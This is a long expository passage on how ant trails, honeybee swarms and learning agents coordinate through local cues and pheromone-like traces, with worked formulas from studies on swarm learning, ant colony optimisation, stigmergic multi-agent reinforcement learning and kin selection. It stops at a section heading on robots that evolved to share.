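The researchers fitted the choice formula to the behaviour of whole colonies, and several individual rules could produce the same result, so the formula does not necessarily describe what each ant does. In *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*, Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012) therefore tracked individual ants exploring an empty arena. They estimated the pheromone at each spot from the number of ants that had passed it, and compared about 600,000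 recorded movements with the estimated amounts to each ant's left and right.

The ants turned towards the side with more pheromone, by an angle proportional to

$$\frac{L-R}{L+R}$$

where $L$ and $R$ are the amounts on the ant's left and right. This is a form of Weber's law, under which an animal responds to the relative difference between two stimuli. An ant with 30 units on its left and 10 on its right turns half as far as it would if all the pheromone were on the left. With 300 and 100 units it turns by the same angle, whereas the choice formula predicts a stronger preference. Very weak trails were an exception, probably because the ants could not smell them. The ants' speed barely depended on the pheromone, and they reacted only to what lay within about a centimetre in front of them.

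Yet when Perna and colleagues simulated ants that follow this proportional rule, they formed trails and chose a single branch, as real ants do. This happens because ants do not walk exactly where they aim. Their headings varied at random by about 35 degrees, roughly as much as the largest average turn that pheromone caused. An ant's actual heading is its preferred turn plus this random part, and the chance that the sum points left rises along an S-shaped curve as the preferred turn to the left grows. The group therefore responds much as the older formula describes, although no ant reacts disproportionately to the stronger trail.

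### When the feedback picks the worse path

The feedback that makes a colony agree can also keep it from switching to a better option. Researchers gave Argentine ants a long path first and added a shorter one after a trail had formed. In most trials, the majority of the ants stayed on the long path.

The choice formula shows why. If 200 ants have marked the long path and none the new short one, the next ant takes the short path with probability $20^2/(220^2+20^2)$, or about one in 120. The short path's timing advantage only matters once ants use it, and almost none do. Evaporation does not solve the problem, because the ants on the long path keep renewing its scent. In models, a colony can remain on an old trail for much longer than the pheromone lasts.

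Colonies can sometimes leave an established trail for a new one, however. In *Effect of the land area elevation on the collective choice in ants*, colonies of *Myrmica rubra* and *Lasius niger* chose between a rising and a falling branch that led to the same sugar solution. They preferred the rising branch in about 90 per cent of trials. When the researchers added the rising branch 20 minutes after the falling one, the colonies still moved most of their foragers to it in 72 per cent of trials. One likely reason for the difference is that an ant can feel a slope as soon as it steps on a branch but can't feel a path's length at its start. A newcomer may therefore prefer the rising branch before any ant has marked it.

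How strictly the ants follow the trail matters too. In *Stigmergic optimal transport*, Krishnan and Mahadevan (2026) modelled agents that follow a trail, renew it and adjust their route to shorten the journey. Curved trails straightened over repeated trips. Where part of the ground slowed the agents down, the trail bent at the boundary as light does when it enters glass, which gives the fastest route. The results were best when the pull of the trail and the random variation in heading were about equally strong. Agents wandered and formed no firm trail when the pull was weaker, and reinforced detours too early when it was stronger. However, each simulated agent improves its route by calculating how a change of direction would affect the rest of the journey. Following a scent does not require that calculation, and the study does not test whether ants do anything like it.

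### Encounters, thresholds and quorums

A worker ant may also judge what the colony needs by its encounter rate, meaning how often it bumps into nestmates. If the number of ants in a chamber doubles and they walk at the same speed, each ant meets others about twice as often, so it can sense how crowded the chamber is without counting or recognising nestmates.

A response threshold is the strength of a stimulus, such as a scent or contact with other workers, at which a worker begins a task. Suppose that ten workers have thresholds of 1 to 10 for clearing waste, and that the smell of waste has a strength of 3.5. Three workers start clearing. If they can't keep up and the smell rises to 6.5, three more join in, and as it fades the workers stop. If the three most sensitive workers die, the smell rises until others take over, without any ant noticing the loss. This works because the workers differ.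 If all ten had the same threshold, either all or none would clear waste, just as two robots with the same learning rule can both drive into the tunnel at once. In real colonies, thresholds vary with age, body size, health and caste.

A quorum is the minimum number of individuals at a site that triggers a joint decision. Each insect again relies on a local cue, the number of nestmates it finds there. When a honeybee swarm is searching for a new home, it takes off for a site once a quorum of bees has gathered there, even if some scouts are still visiting others.

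### One dance at a time

When a honeybee swarm needs a home, most of the bees stay still in a cluster while scouts look for sites. A typical swarm of 10,000 has about 200 to 500 scouts. After inspecting a site, a scout returns and performs a waggle dance, which shows other bees where the site is. The better the site seemed, the longer the scout dances. Other scouts follow a dance, inspect the site and then dance for it too.

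The weighted voter model reduces this process to three steps that every scout repeats:

1. The bee visits its current site and gets an estimate $r$ of its quality, between 0 and 1. The estimate may be somewhat off.
2. It returns and advertises the site with a frequency proportional to $r$.
3. It adopts the site in the first advertisement that it meets, whatever it thought of its own.

In the third step, a bee is more likely to come across a dance for a good site, because those dances last longer. The bee doesn't compare anything or learn how good the dancer found the site.

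Suppose 100 scouts divide evenly between two sites with qualities of 0.8 and 0.4. The better site gets $50 \times 0.8 = 40$ units of dancing and the other gets $50 \times 0.4 = 20$, so the first dance a scout encounters is for the better site two times out of three. After one round, two-thirds of the scouts are at that site on average. More scouts then dance for it in the next round, and its share rises to four-fifths.

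| Round | Share of scouts at the better site | Average quality of the scouts' sites |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 8/9 | 0.76 |

The ratio of scouts at the two sites doubles every round, because one site is twice as good. It goes from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1, and passes 100:1 in the seventh round. If the qualities were 0.8 and 0.7, the ratio would grow by only a seventh each round and take 35 rounds to pass 100:1.

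If the sites are equally good, the ratio changes only by chance. This is consistent with how bees forage. Bonabeau and colleagues report that a bee colony with two identical food sources at the same distance uses both equally, while ants on the equal bridge converge on one branch. Ants join the stronger trail more than in proportion to its strength, whereas bees in the voter model respond to dances only in proportion.

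### From the swarm's shares to a learner's policy

Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues (2024), in *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent*, proved that the voter model is mathematically the same as a certain kind of reinforcement learning. Their learner faces a multi-armed bandit, a problem with several actions and no changing state, like a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The learner stores only a policy, a probability $\pi_a$ for each action $a$. If it takes action $k$ and receives reward $r$, it updates the policy as follows:

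$$\pi_k \leftarrow \pi_k + \alpha\,\frac{r}{v}\,(1-\pi_k), \qquad \pi_a \leftarrow \pi_a - \alpha\,\frac{r}{v}\,\pi_a \ \text{ for every other action } a$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $v$ is the average reward that the current policy brings. Every reward makes the action more likely, and larger rewards have a larger effect. Soma and colleagues call the rule Maynard-Cross Learning. It modifies Cross Learning, an older rule named after the economist John Cross, by dividing by $v$.

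In the proof, $\pi_a$ is both the learner's probability of taking action $a$ and the share of the swarm's scouts committed to site $a$. Picking a scout at random and looking at its site is therefore the same as drawing an action from the learner's policy. The rest of the proof is about the influence of a single dancer.

1. A bee has come back from site $k$ with an estimate $r$. Each bee near it adopts the first dance it meets, which is this bee's dance with probability $r$ divided by the sum of all the estimates in the neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has $M$ bees with an average estimate of $v$, the probability is $r/(Mv)$.
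2. Of these $M$ neighbours, $M\pi_a$ are committed to site $a$. The dancer therefore wins over $M\pi_a \times r/(Mv) = \pi_a r/v$ of them on average. The size of the neighbourhood cancels out.
3. In a swarm of $N$ scouts, that is a share of $\frac{1}{N}\frac{r}{v}\pi_a$ moving from site $a$ to site $k$. Adding up the gains from all the other sites, site $k$ gains $\frac{1}{N}\frac{r}{v}(1-\pi_k)$. These are the learner's two updates, with a learning rate of $1/N$.
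4. Now add up the influence of all $N$ scouts. If $q_a$ is the true quality of site $a$, its share changes by

$$\Delta\pi_a = \pi_a\,\frac{q_a - v}{v}$$

5. The learner's average change, over the actions that its policy might pick, is the same expression when its learning rate is 1. The swarm therefore moves in one round exactly as the learner moves on average in one update.

A site's new share is its old share times its quality, divided by the average quality. For the two sites above, the average quality starts at 0.6, so the better site's share rises from one half to $0.5 \times 0.8/0.6$, or two-thirds.

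Half the time, the learner tries the better site, and the probability of that site rises by $\frac{0.8}{0.6} \times 0.5$, or two-thirds. The other half of the time, it tries the worse site, and the probability of the better one falls by $\frac{0.4}{0.6} \times 0.5$, or one-third. The average gain is one-sixth, as in the swarm. But a learner could not actually take such large steps, because a rise of two-thirds from one half gives a probability above 1. It would have to use a small learning rate and take many steps, or try many actions at once and average the results. A swarm does the latter. Each of 100 scouts moves the shares by only a hundredth of the amounts above, and the errors of individual bees largely cancel.

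In simulations, the swarm accordingly agreed much faster than when each bee learnt separately with this rule. A scout in the model remembers one site and one estimate and forgets both when it adopts another, so what the swarm has learnt exists only in how the scouts are distributed. The equation in step 4 is a form of the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how types with above-average fitness become more common under natural selection. The proof shows that a swarm learns by trial and error in the same sense that a population adapts under selection, but it gives no reason to think that a swarm plans ahead or forms a model of its surroundings. Maynard-Cross Learning is a weak bandit algorithm, and Soma and colleagues expect it to be of little use outside the study of swarms.

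The same paper describes a second way of copying, imitation of success. Each individual meets another at random and switches to its choice with a probability equal to the other's payoff. This corresponds to Cross Learning in its original form. If individuals start evenly split between sites with payoffs of 0.8 and 0.4, the better site's share rises to only 60 per cent in one round, compared with 67 per cent with dances. Each individual must also know the other's payoff, which a bee following a dance does not need to know.

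### How many scouts and how many dances?

The proof holds exactly for an infinite, well-mixed swarm in which every scout has many neighbours, so that each neighbourhood has the same proportions of dancers as the whole swarm. Soma and colleagues assume that the swarm mixes because returning scouts walk at random in the cluster. They then simulated smaller groups choosing among ten sites with qualities spread between 0 and 1. Five hundred scouts were enough to follow the equation closely and agree on the best site, but much smaller swarms often agreed on a worse one.

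Part of the reason is that a swarm can lose track of a good site by chance. Suppose a single scout has found a site twice as good as the one all the others dance for. The scout wins two followers on average, but has about a one in seven chance of winning none. It then follows another dance, and nobody is left to advertise the site. Counting later rounds, the swarm loses the site about one time in five. If ten scouts start at the site, losing it is very unlikely. A swarm of 500 that spreads evenly over ten sites has 50 scouts at each, but a swarm of ten has only one.

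In the simulations, as few as five neighbours were enough for the swarm to behave much as the theory predicts. The following table gives the better site's expected share after one round in the two-site example, starting from an even split.

| Dancers that a scout could meet | Better site's share after one round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 5 | 64% |
| Very many | 67% |

A scout that sees only one neighbour dance copies it, however brief the dance, so the site's quality has no effect. If the scout sees two, quality matters whenever they dance for different sites. A few observations are therefore enough, as they were in the Observer Model of Leung and colleagues, and a bee doesn't need to know which nestmate it saw.

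Soma and colleagues also tried rules under which a bee compares another bee's estimate with its own before switching. In most conditions these were faster than blind copying. But biologists have found little evidence that bees compare sites this way when looking for a nest. Soma and colleagues suggest that blind copying may be less demanding, since bees need not exchange any numbers.

The model leaves out several things that real bees do. Scouts sometimes commit to a site without having seen a dance, which works like the random exploration of a Q-learner. They may also be recruited away before they finish dancing. Scouts also use stop signals to interrupt dancers, a process called cross-inhibition. When two sites are about equally good, a steady flow of new commitments can keep the swarm divided, and the stop signals break the deadlock. The model also has no quorum, and its bees do not learn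 as individuals, although there is evidence that bees foraging for food do.

Pure copying has the same weakness as a strong ant trail. Once every scout is at one site, none dances for any other, so the swarm can't respond if another site improves. Real colonies keep some variety. Some bees commit to a site spontaneously, and biologists have described ants that wander off in search of alternatives and do not recruit others.

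### When one choice affects the value of another

A nest site is equally good however many scouts choose it, but the payoff of many other options depends on how many others choose them, and the proof also covers such cases. Soma and colleagues simulated 2,000 foragers choosing between two food sites. Both sites had a basic quality of 0.7, which crowding reduced by 0.1 times the share of foragers at site A and by 0.4 times the share at site B. Through copying, the foragers divided themselves between the sites, with about 80 per cent at site A. The losses from crowding are equal at that split, since $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.4 \times 0.2$.

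The weighted voter rule does not solve a social dilemma. Suppose a large population plays the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs, with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, and everyone then copies by this rule. If half of them cooperate at first, cooperators earn 1.5 on average, defectors earn 2.5 and the population as a whole averages 2. The share of cooperators falls to $0.5 \times 1.5/2$, or 37.5 per cent, and then to 24 per cent in the next round. The average payoff falls from 2 to 1.75, then to about 1.5, and keeps falling towards 1.

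The population still behaves like one learner, but that learner plays against copies of itself and comes to favour defection, as independent Q-learners do. So a swarm's skill at picking a nest can't explain why its scouts work for the swarm and dance according to what they found. The model assumes that they do both, and the reasons lie in how a worker benefits from the colony's success.

### Trails as a learner's parameters

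Engineers have turned the ants' trail into a method for solving problems such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle (2006), in *Ant Colony Optimization*, describe how it works. A number of simulated ants each build a complete tour, moving from city to city. Every link between two cities carries a number $\tau$, its artificial pheromone, and an ant prefers links that are short and have a lot of it. When all the ants have finished, the program updates each link:

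$$\tau \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,\tau + \sum_{\text{ants that used the link}} \frac{Q}{\text{length of the ant's tour}}$$

The evaporation rate $\rho$ gradually reduces the influence of old tours, and $Q$ is a constant. Suppose two links both have a pheromone value of 1, with $\rho = 0.1$ and $Q = 10$. One ant used the first link in a tour of length 10, and another used the second in a tour of length 20. The new values are 1.9 and 1.4. If nothing else distinguishes the links, the next ant has a 58 per cent chance of taking the first.

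The simulated ants have more information than real ones. They keep a record of where they have been, and in this version they lay pheromone only after finishing a tour, in an amount that depends on its length. Some real ants similarly lay more pheromone for richer food. When real ants cross a bridge, however, the shorter path gains its advantage mainly because they complete it sooner.

Nicolas Meuleau and Marco Dorigo showed in 2002 that some of these algorithms approximate stochastic gradient ascent, a standard way for a program to learn. Such a program adjusts its parameters in small steps in whichever direction raises its average score, and it estimates that direction from random samples. Here the parameters are the pheromone values and each ant's tour is a sample. Suppose that an ant at a fork takes branch A with probability $p = \tau_A/(\tau_A+\tau_B)$ and goes on to finish a tour of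 quality $F$. With a step size $c$, the gradient method would then make the changes

$$\Delta\tau_A = c\,F\,\frac{1-p}{\tau_A}, \qquad \Delta\tau_B = -\,c\,F\,\frac{1-p}{\tau_B}$$

The branch the ant took gains pheromone in proportion to the quality of the tour, and the other branch loses some. Laying pheromone and letting it evaporate has roughly the same effect, except that evaporation also weakens links at forks the ant never reached. Like the bee swarm's rule, this rule strengthens whatever an agent just tried, and strengthens it more if the result was good.

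The gradient method also gets stuck, much like a colony on an old trail. When $p$ is close to 1, almost every ant takes branch A, so the program gets hardly any evidence about branch B. Designers have added safeguards. In a version called MAX–MIN Ant System, only the best ant lays pheromone, and every link's value has to stay between a lower and an upper limit, so no link becomes so faint that ants stop trying it. In Ant Colony System, each ant removes a little pheromone from the link it has just crossed, which makes later ants more likely to go another way. Both versions have been proved to find a best solution eventually, but the proofs don't establish how long that takes.

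## Can learning agents coordinate through traces they leave behind?

The artificial ants in ant colony optimisation all use the same fixed formula to respond to trails, and only the pheromone values change. An independent learner can instead observe traces and learn from its own rewards how to respond to them. Engineers have tried this mostly with simulated robots.

### What a trace adds to a local view

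Suppose a robot reaches the mouth of a tunnel and can see only the two cells ahead. Half the time, another robot is further in. Driving in is worth 10 if the tunnel is empty and −2 if it is occupied, and waiting is worth 3 either way. A learner that can't tell the two cases apart values driving in at 4, the average, so it always drives in. Suppose instead that every robot leaves a mark at the mouth as it enters, and that the mark fades after a while. The learner can then value driving in separately for each case, so it drives in when there is no mark and waits when there is one, which earns 6.5 on average.

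Even with the mark, each robot's learning target keeps moving, because the mark's meaning can change while the other robots are still learning. A fresh mark may at first mean that a robot is stuck in the tunnel, and later that one is about to come out with a load.

A trace can help even an agent that works alone. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, describe a cart that shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point with three identical-looking positions in between. The cart can't see whether it is loaded. If it always does the same thing in places that look the same, it gets stuck at one end. They add a single bit outside the cart, which it can read, set and clear. The cart can then set the bit at the unloading point, drive right while the bit is set, clear it at the loading point and drive left. It still has no internal memory, but its current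 view includes what it needs to know about the past. It learns when to write the bit in the same way it learns to steer.

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) formalize this idea in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made a particular different observation earlier. For example, a folded page corner guarantees that the reader once saw the page unfolded. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, the agent can drop at least one observation from that history without losing information about what it will observe next.

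Martin and colleagues had agents look for a goal on a 13 by 13 grid while seeing only the area around them. Simple Q-learners that could see the shortest path to the goal earned more reward with 16 adjustable numbers per action than learners that could not see it did with 64. The visible path also shows the agent where to go, so some of this gain probably has little to do with memory. But they also tested paths that formed as the agent moved, which are closer to a real trail, and report that leaving a path behind can be enough to reduce the memory an agent needs.

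### Robots in a narrow tunnel

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Aina and Ha, 2025) reports the most detailed test with several learners. Its simulated robots fetch pellets through a narrow tunnel and carry them home. Two robots can't occupy the same cell, so a few that meet head-on can block the tunnel for everyone. At each step, a robot moves one cell in one of four directions or stops. It knows its own position, heading, last action, number of collisions, distance from home and the pellets, and current task, such as digging or going home. It learns about the other robots only by colliding with them and by reading the virtual pheromone in nearby cells.

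The pheromone is a number that the program stores for each cell. If $\tau$ is the current level, $\rho$ the decay rate and $b$ the amount added, the next level is

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = (1-\rho)\,\tau + b$$

With a decay rate of 0.1, a cell keeps 90 per cent of its pheromone in each step if no robot comes by. The level halves when $0.9^n = \tfrac{1}{2}$, which gives $n = \ln 0.5/\ln 0.9$, or about 6.6 steps. If a robot adds $b$ in every step, the level $\tau$ in an empty cell rises until the loss equals the gain, so $0.1\,\tau = b$ and $\tau = 10b$. It takes 22 steps to get 90 per cent of the way there. With less traffic, the level moves up and down between two values.

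| A robot passes every | Level just after it passes | Level just before the next one |
|---|---|---|
| step | 10*b* | 9*b* |
| 5 steps | 2.4*b* | 1.4*b* |
| 10 steps | 1.5*b* | 0.5*b* |
| 20 steps | 1.1*b* | 0.1*b* |

A level of 5*b* can only come from heavy traffic, because a single pass adds no more than *b*. A level of 0.5*b* could mean that one robot passed about seven steps ago, or that robots pass regularly and the next is due. The robots of Aina and Ha have more information, because the map also records whether the last robot was carrying a pellet, what it was doing and which action it took, none of which an ant can smell.

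The decay rate is a compromise. At 0.01, the half-life would be 69 steps, and a robot would be reacting to traffic that had left long before. *From Pheromones to Policies* (2025) models worms that leave pheromone on food patches. It notes that a very persistent trace can also keep a swarm on its old choice, as happens with ants. It also shows that the pheromone update in its model is equivalent to Cross Learning, the rule that also describes swarms that imitate success.

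After weighting, each robot earns 0.5 for a step towards its current goal, 10 for picking up a pellet and 20 for delivering it, and loses 0.4 if it collides without a load. In most versions of the experiment, the team shares the rewards for pellets equally. This makes the task mainly a coordination problem, since a robot gains when another robot gets through.

The robots are independent Q-learners with neural networks, trained in a fixed order called a curriculum. Two robots first learn at the same time. A third then joins and learns from scratch while the first two keep their policies fixed, and further robots are added one at a time in the same way.

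The table gives the number of pellets delivered per episode of 5,000 steps. Independent DQN uses Q-learning with neural networks but no traces or curriculum. MADDPG and MAPPO are standard methods that use information about all the agents during training.

| Robots | Traces and curriculum | Independent DQN | MAPPO | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 43 | 43 | 33 |
| 2 | 87 | 63 | 99 | 33 |
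| 3 | 102 | 99 | 92 | 17 |
| 4 | 115 | 73 | 57 | 28 |
| 5 | 114 | 79 | 21 | 3 |
| 6 | 105 | 43 | 22 | 3 |
| 8 | 110 | 35 | 2 | 1 |

Aina and Ha conclude that MADDPG fails beyond two robots, and their results support this. But MADDPG is a weak comparison for the full method, because independent learners without traces delivered 99 pellets with three robots, against 102 for the full method. The gap becomes large only with four robots.

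With the full method, eight robots deliver slightly fewer pellets than four, and only about 2.4 times as many as one robot alone. The four extra robots don't increase deliveries, but they have learnt not to get in the way, which the other methods failed to teach them.

The robots keep tunnels clear partly by leaving some of the team idle. Three robots trained with traces carried equal loads. With four or five, some carried much more than others, and in one test with five, two stayed idle while the rest fetched pellets. The working robots often formed two lanes, one going in and one coming out. Aina and Ha point to biological work in which idleness and unequal workloads likewise prevent clogging in crowded tunnels. Sharing the reward is probably essential here, because a robot rewarded only for its own pellets would have no reason to stay idle.

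### Traces or curriculum?

Aina and Ha tested the effect of each component by training teams of one to five robots in four ways: with individual rewards, with shared rewards, with shared rewards and traces, and with shared rewards, traces and the curriculum. The first two methods worked for one or two robots but did much worse as the team grew. Adding traces improved the results for three and four robots, but five could still jam the tunnel. With the curriculum, the robots stopped jamming the tunnel and collected the most pellets at every team size.

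The experiment did not test a curriculum without traces. Traces clearly help robots that all learn at once, up to a team of four, but it is unknown whether larger teams still need them once the robots learn one at a time. The curriculum could do a lot by itself. A newcomer joins teammates that no longer change, so the best response to them stays the same. It also enters a tunnel that others already use well, and because the reward is shared, its best choice may be to keep out. That would give the robots different roles from the start, whereas identical robots that learn together tend to make the same choice at the same time. Consistent with this, the workloads were more unequal with the curriculum than with traces alone.

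Aina and Ha also write the density of robots in the tunnel into the pheromone map, so if three robots are in a tunnel ten cells long, the map shows 0.3. They describe this as a key reason why the method scales, since a robot can use the density to decide whether to go in or stay at home. But density is a group-level signal, like the market price, and a robot would not get it from marks on the nearest few cells. A simulation can count the robots, but real robots would need another source for the number. One suggestion is a set of synchronised servers that combine what all the robots observe. Such servers would be a shared memory, and the robots would again depend on a working network.

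### Leading a swarm by its trail

A few trained agents can also use traces to change what a larger group does. Pitteri, Guizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Ant swarm functional control via stigmergic Reinforcement Learning agents*, put 30 of them among 300 simulated ants on a grid of 32 by 32 cells. The ants do not learn. Each moves to a neighbouring cell with a probability proportional to

$$w\left(1+\frac{\tau}{1+\delta\,\tau}\right)^{\beta}$$

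where $\tau$ is the pheromone in that cell and $w$ makes sharp turns less likely. Ants with a small $\delta$ have a keen sense of smell, and ants with a large $\beta$ follow it with little randomness. An ant drops 0.01 units of pheromone in each step, and the trail loses 1.5 per cent per step, so it takes 46 steps to halve.

With $\delta = 0.3$ and $\beta = 4.5$, one ant's drop makes a cell only about 5 per cent more attractive than an unmarked one, which is too little to start a trail. According to the theory behind the model, trails form at this $\delta$ only when $\beta$ is above about 6.8, and ants on their own do wander at random below that value. A trained agent drops 1 unit per step, which makes a cell 13 times as attractive as an unmarked one. Together, the 30 agents lay 30 units per step, while the 300 ants lay only 3.

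With so much more pheromone around, almost any extra agents might have an effect. Pitteri and colleagues therefore ran a control, in which they added 30 ants that drop as much as the trained agents but walk like ordinary ants. They scored each run for how well the ants gathered on thin, connected trails. The best possible score is 0, which a single unbranched trail with all the ants and pheromone on it would get. Every separate patch of pheromone lowers the score, and in practice networks of trails score above about −1.6. The averages cover 42 combinations of $\delta$ and $\beta$:

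| Added to the 300 ants | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −5.99 |
| 30 ants with extra pheromone | −3.63 |
| 30 trained agents | −1.43 |

Extra pheromone alone accounted for about half the improvement, but it made the agents cluster. They formed trails only when they had learnt where to walk. In test scenes, an agent on a trail continued along it about 80 per cent of the time, and an agent next to a gap tended to fill it.

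The average of −1.43 is only slightly better than the threshold of −1.6, and single runs varied by about as much as the average itself. Pitteri and colleagues repeated the training ten times from scratch. Seven of the resulting policies worked well, two failed occasionally and one formed no trails. When the ants were very noisy and could hardly smell, the agents still laid clear trails but the ants did not follow them. Agents trained with just one kind of ant had nearly the same average, −1.44, when tested on all 42 kinds. Fifteen agents were enough, ten fell slightly short and five were too few to maintain a trail.

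These 30 agents were trained centrally. They shared one policy and sent their experience to a central learner, which updated the policy after each episode. Each agent got its own reward, based on the pheromone and ants in the 9 by 9 cells around it, and once trained it acted only on what it could see in those cells. It could also see other trained agents there, so although the agents influenced the ants only through pheromone, they didn't have to rely on it to find one another.

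### Traces without memory

A trace is useful only to an agent that can interpret it. Khushiyant (2025), in *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems*, switched traces and private memory on and off separately. The agents forage on a grid, following hand-written rules, and do not learn. They can remember where they found food, met danger, saw other agents or explored, and they can leave marks of the same four kinds. Memories and marks both fade with time. The scores below combine food, exploration and coordination, averaged over 50 runs with seven agents on a 15-by-15 grid.

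| Agents have | Score | Food per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and traces | 1,654 | 110 |
| Memory only | 1,564 | 104 |
| Neither, moving at random | 1,117 | 74 |
| Neither, following the usual rules | 927 | 62 |
| Traces only | 910 | 61 |

Memory alone raises the score by 69 per cent, and traces alone have no effect. Adding traces to memory raises the score another 6 per cent, but scores varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of over 300 points) that chance could explain this difference. Khushiyant concludes that agents need memory to interpret traces, and that without it they follow marks to food that is gone.

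This conclusion depends on the model's rules. A trace multiplies the strength of a memory that the agent already has, so it does little for an agent without memories. The cart of Peshkin and colleagues has no memory either, but one external bit is enough for it because it learns what the bit means. The foragers in the model can't learn to ignore misleading traces.

Density matters as well, as it does for termites. With 20 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, agents with only traces collected 33 per cent less food than those with memory. With 625 agents on the same grid, they collected 13 per cent less but scored higher overall, 104 against 77. Khushiyant therefore recommends traces for crowds of more than about 0.2 agents per cell. But the score also counts exploration and moves guided by several agents' matching marks, so memory is still the better choice when food is the main goal.

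### Pushing the same load

Agents can also coordinate through an object that they all touch. Bloom, Paliwal and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Global State Prediction*, simulated four robots that grip one load and must move it past obstacles to a goal. Each robot senses the directions of the goal and the load, the load's remaining distance to the goal, its own wheel speeds and anything close by. In the basic version, the robots send no messages. If a robot steers towards the goal and the load swings sideways, the other robots' actions caused the difference. Like a termites' pile, the load's position is the result of everyone's work so far, but the push lasts only as long as the robots keep pushing.

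The robots get a higher reward when the load moves straight towards the goal, and a small penalty when obstacles are close. Since they can't move without the load, their goals nearly always match. The researchers pooled the robots' experience to train one policy and copied it to all of them, so the training was again partly central. They tested each policy in 100 random layouts. The table shows how often the robots delivered the load in time with TD3, the most advanced of the four learning methods.

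| Obstacles | No messages | One number from each robot |
|---|---|---|
| Two cylinders | 91% | 97% |
| Four cylinders | 82% | 85% |
| A wall with a gate | 76% | 84% |

In the second version, each robot broadcasts its average proximity reading. A separate network uses these readings to predict how the load will turn, and every robot gets the prediction as an extra observation. This helped at the gate, where robots sometimes have to move away from the goal to reach the opening, and those without messages did not learn to follow the wall. Bloom and colleagues also tried sharing every robot's position and velocity. With four cylinders, this worked about as well as the prediction, but it did worse in the other two settings, although the robots had much more information.

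Robots can also learn less from the load when the team changes. With eight robots, up to six of which could break down and let go, teams without messages still succeeded in 83 per cent of runs past two cylinders, compared with 89 per cent with full sharing and 95 per cent with the prediction.

### Who designs the trace?

Researchers have designed most of these traces themselves. *PooL* (2022) credits Phe-Q, a method from 2001, with bringing pheromone into reinforcement learning. *Stigmergic Independent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) used a map of digital pheromone to help simulated agents, such as drones, move into a target shape. Besides using the pheromone, the agents compared priorities with their neighbours over a separate channel to avoid conflicts, and a virtual agent averaged their learning updates.

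In *ForMIC* (2020), an agent carrying food lays a trail in which each new mark is 3 per cent weaker than the last. The mark has a strength of 0.74 ten steps from the food and 0.22 after 50 steps, so another agent can tell which way the food lies. This works only if marks already on the ground fade by less than 3 per cent per step, so the designers had to set both decay rates correctly before the agents began learning. *Scalable, Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Methods Inspired by Stigmergy and Ant Colonies* (Nguyen, 2021) gave agents several kinds of pheromone to put on places and on the boxes they were pushing.

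| Work | Who determined the trace | What the agents learnt |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The researchers | How to move in response to it |
| Aina and Ha | The researchers, including its decay and contents | How to respond to it |
| Pitteri and colleagues | The researchers, except for where it goes | Where to walk, and so where to lay it |
| Khushiyant | The researcher | Nothing, because the rules are fixed |
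| Bloom and colleagues | Nobody, since it comes from the physics of the load | How to push and how to react to others' pushes |
| Peshkin and colleagues | The researchers supply a blank bit | When to write it and what it means |

*Individual and Collective Autonomous Development* (2021) observes that researchers have mostly used stigmergy to speed up learning and have rarely had agents learn stigmergy itself. *PooL* similarly criticizes pheromones that designers tailor to one environment, and argues that a learning algorithm should generate the pheromones instead.

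This is hard partly because writing and reading have to develop together. A mark is useless to a reader until writers use it consistently, and writing it brings no benefit until somebody reads it. Learners had the same trouble with reputation labels. The cart avoids the problem because it reads its own marks. In the simpler version of its design, changing the bit takes a whole step, but the cart makes up for that step later when the mark helps it find its way. A robot that uses a step to leave a mark for another robot gains nothing unless it passes the same place again or shares in the other robot's reward.

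## What gives each member a reason to serve the group?

An ant that lays a trail from food to the nest already knows the way, so the trail mainly helps its nestmates. It solves a coordination problem for the ants that follow it, as it did on the bridge with equal branches. But laying the trail takes effort, and Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) point out in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* that showing others where food is also brings competitors to it. An ant that followed trails but never laid one would save the effort and lose very little. This is a social dilemma, which the trail does not solve. The bees' copying rule does not help either, since it spreads defection when a population uses it in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

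### Relatives and police

The biologist William Hamilton gave the standard explanation in 1964. Suppose that an act costs the actor $c$ offspring and gives another individual $b$ more. Genes for the act spread when

$$rb - c > 0$$

Here $r$ is relatedness, which measures how much more likely the two are to share a gene than two random members of the population. It is 1 for clones, 0 for strangers and one half for full siblings in most animals. If an animal gives up one offspring so that its sister can raise three more, the sum is $0.5 \times 3 - 1 = 0.5$, and the behaviour spreads. If it did the same for a stranger, the sum would be $0 \times 3 - 1 = -1$, and the behaviour would die out.

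Relatedness does not remove every conflict inside a colony. Male bees hatch from unfertilised eggs, so a honeybee worker can have sons without mating. Her relatedness is 0.5 to a son, 0.25 to a brother (a son of the queen), 0.375 to a full sister's son and 0.125 to a half-sister's son. Queens mate with many males. If a queen has mated with ten, a tenth of the other workers are a given worker's full sisters, and her average relatedness to the other workers' sons is $0.1 \times 0.375 + 0.9 \times 0.125 = 0.15$.

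A worker does best if she alone lays eggs. But if every worker lays, the colony raises mostly nephews, which are worth less to her than brothers. Workers handle this dilemma by eating each other's eggs, which biologists call worker policing. Each worker has a reason to do this because it replaces nephews with brothers. Once few of these eggs survive, laying them no longer benefits a worker. A worker seems to recognise the queen's eggs by scent, so she can police the colony without knowing which nestmate cheated. In some ants, such as fire ants, workers have no ovaries and can pass on their genes only by helping relatives.

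### Robots that evolved to share

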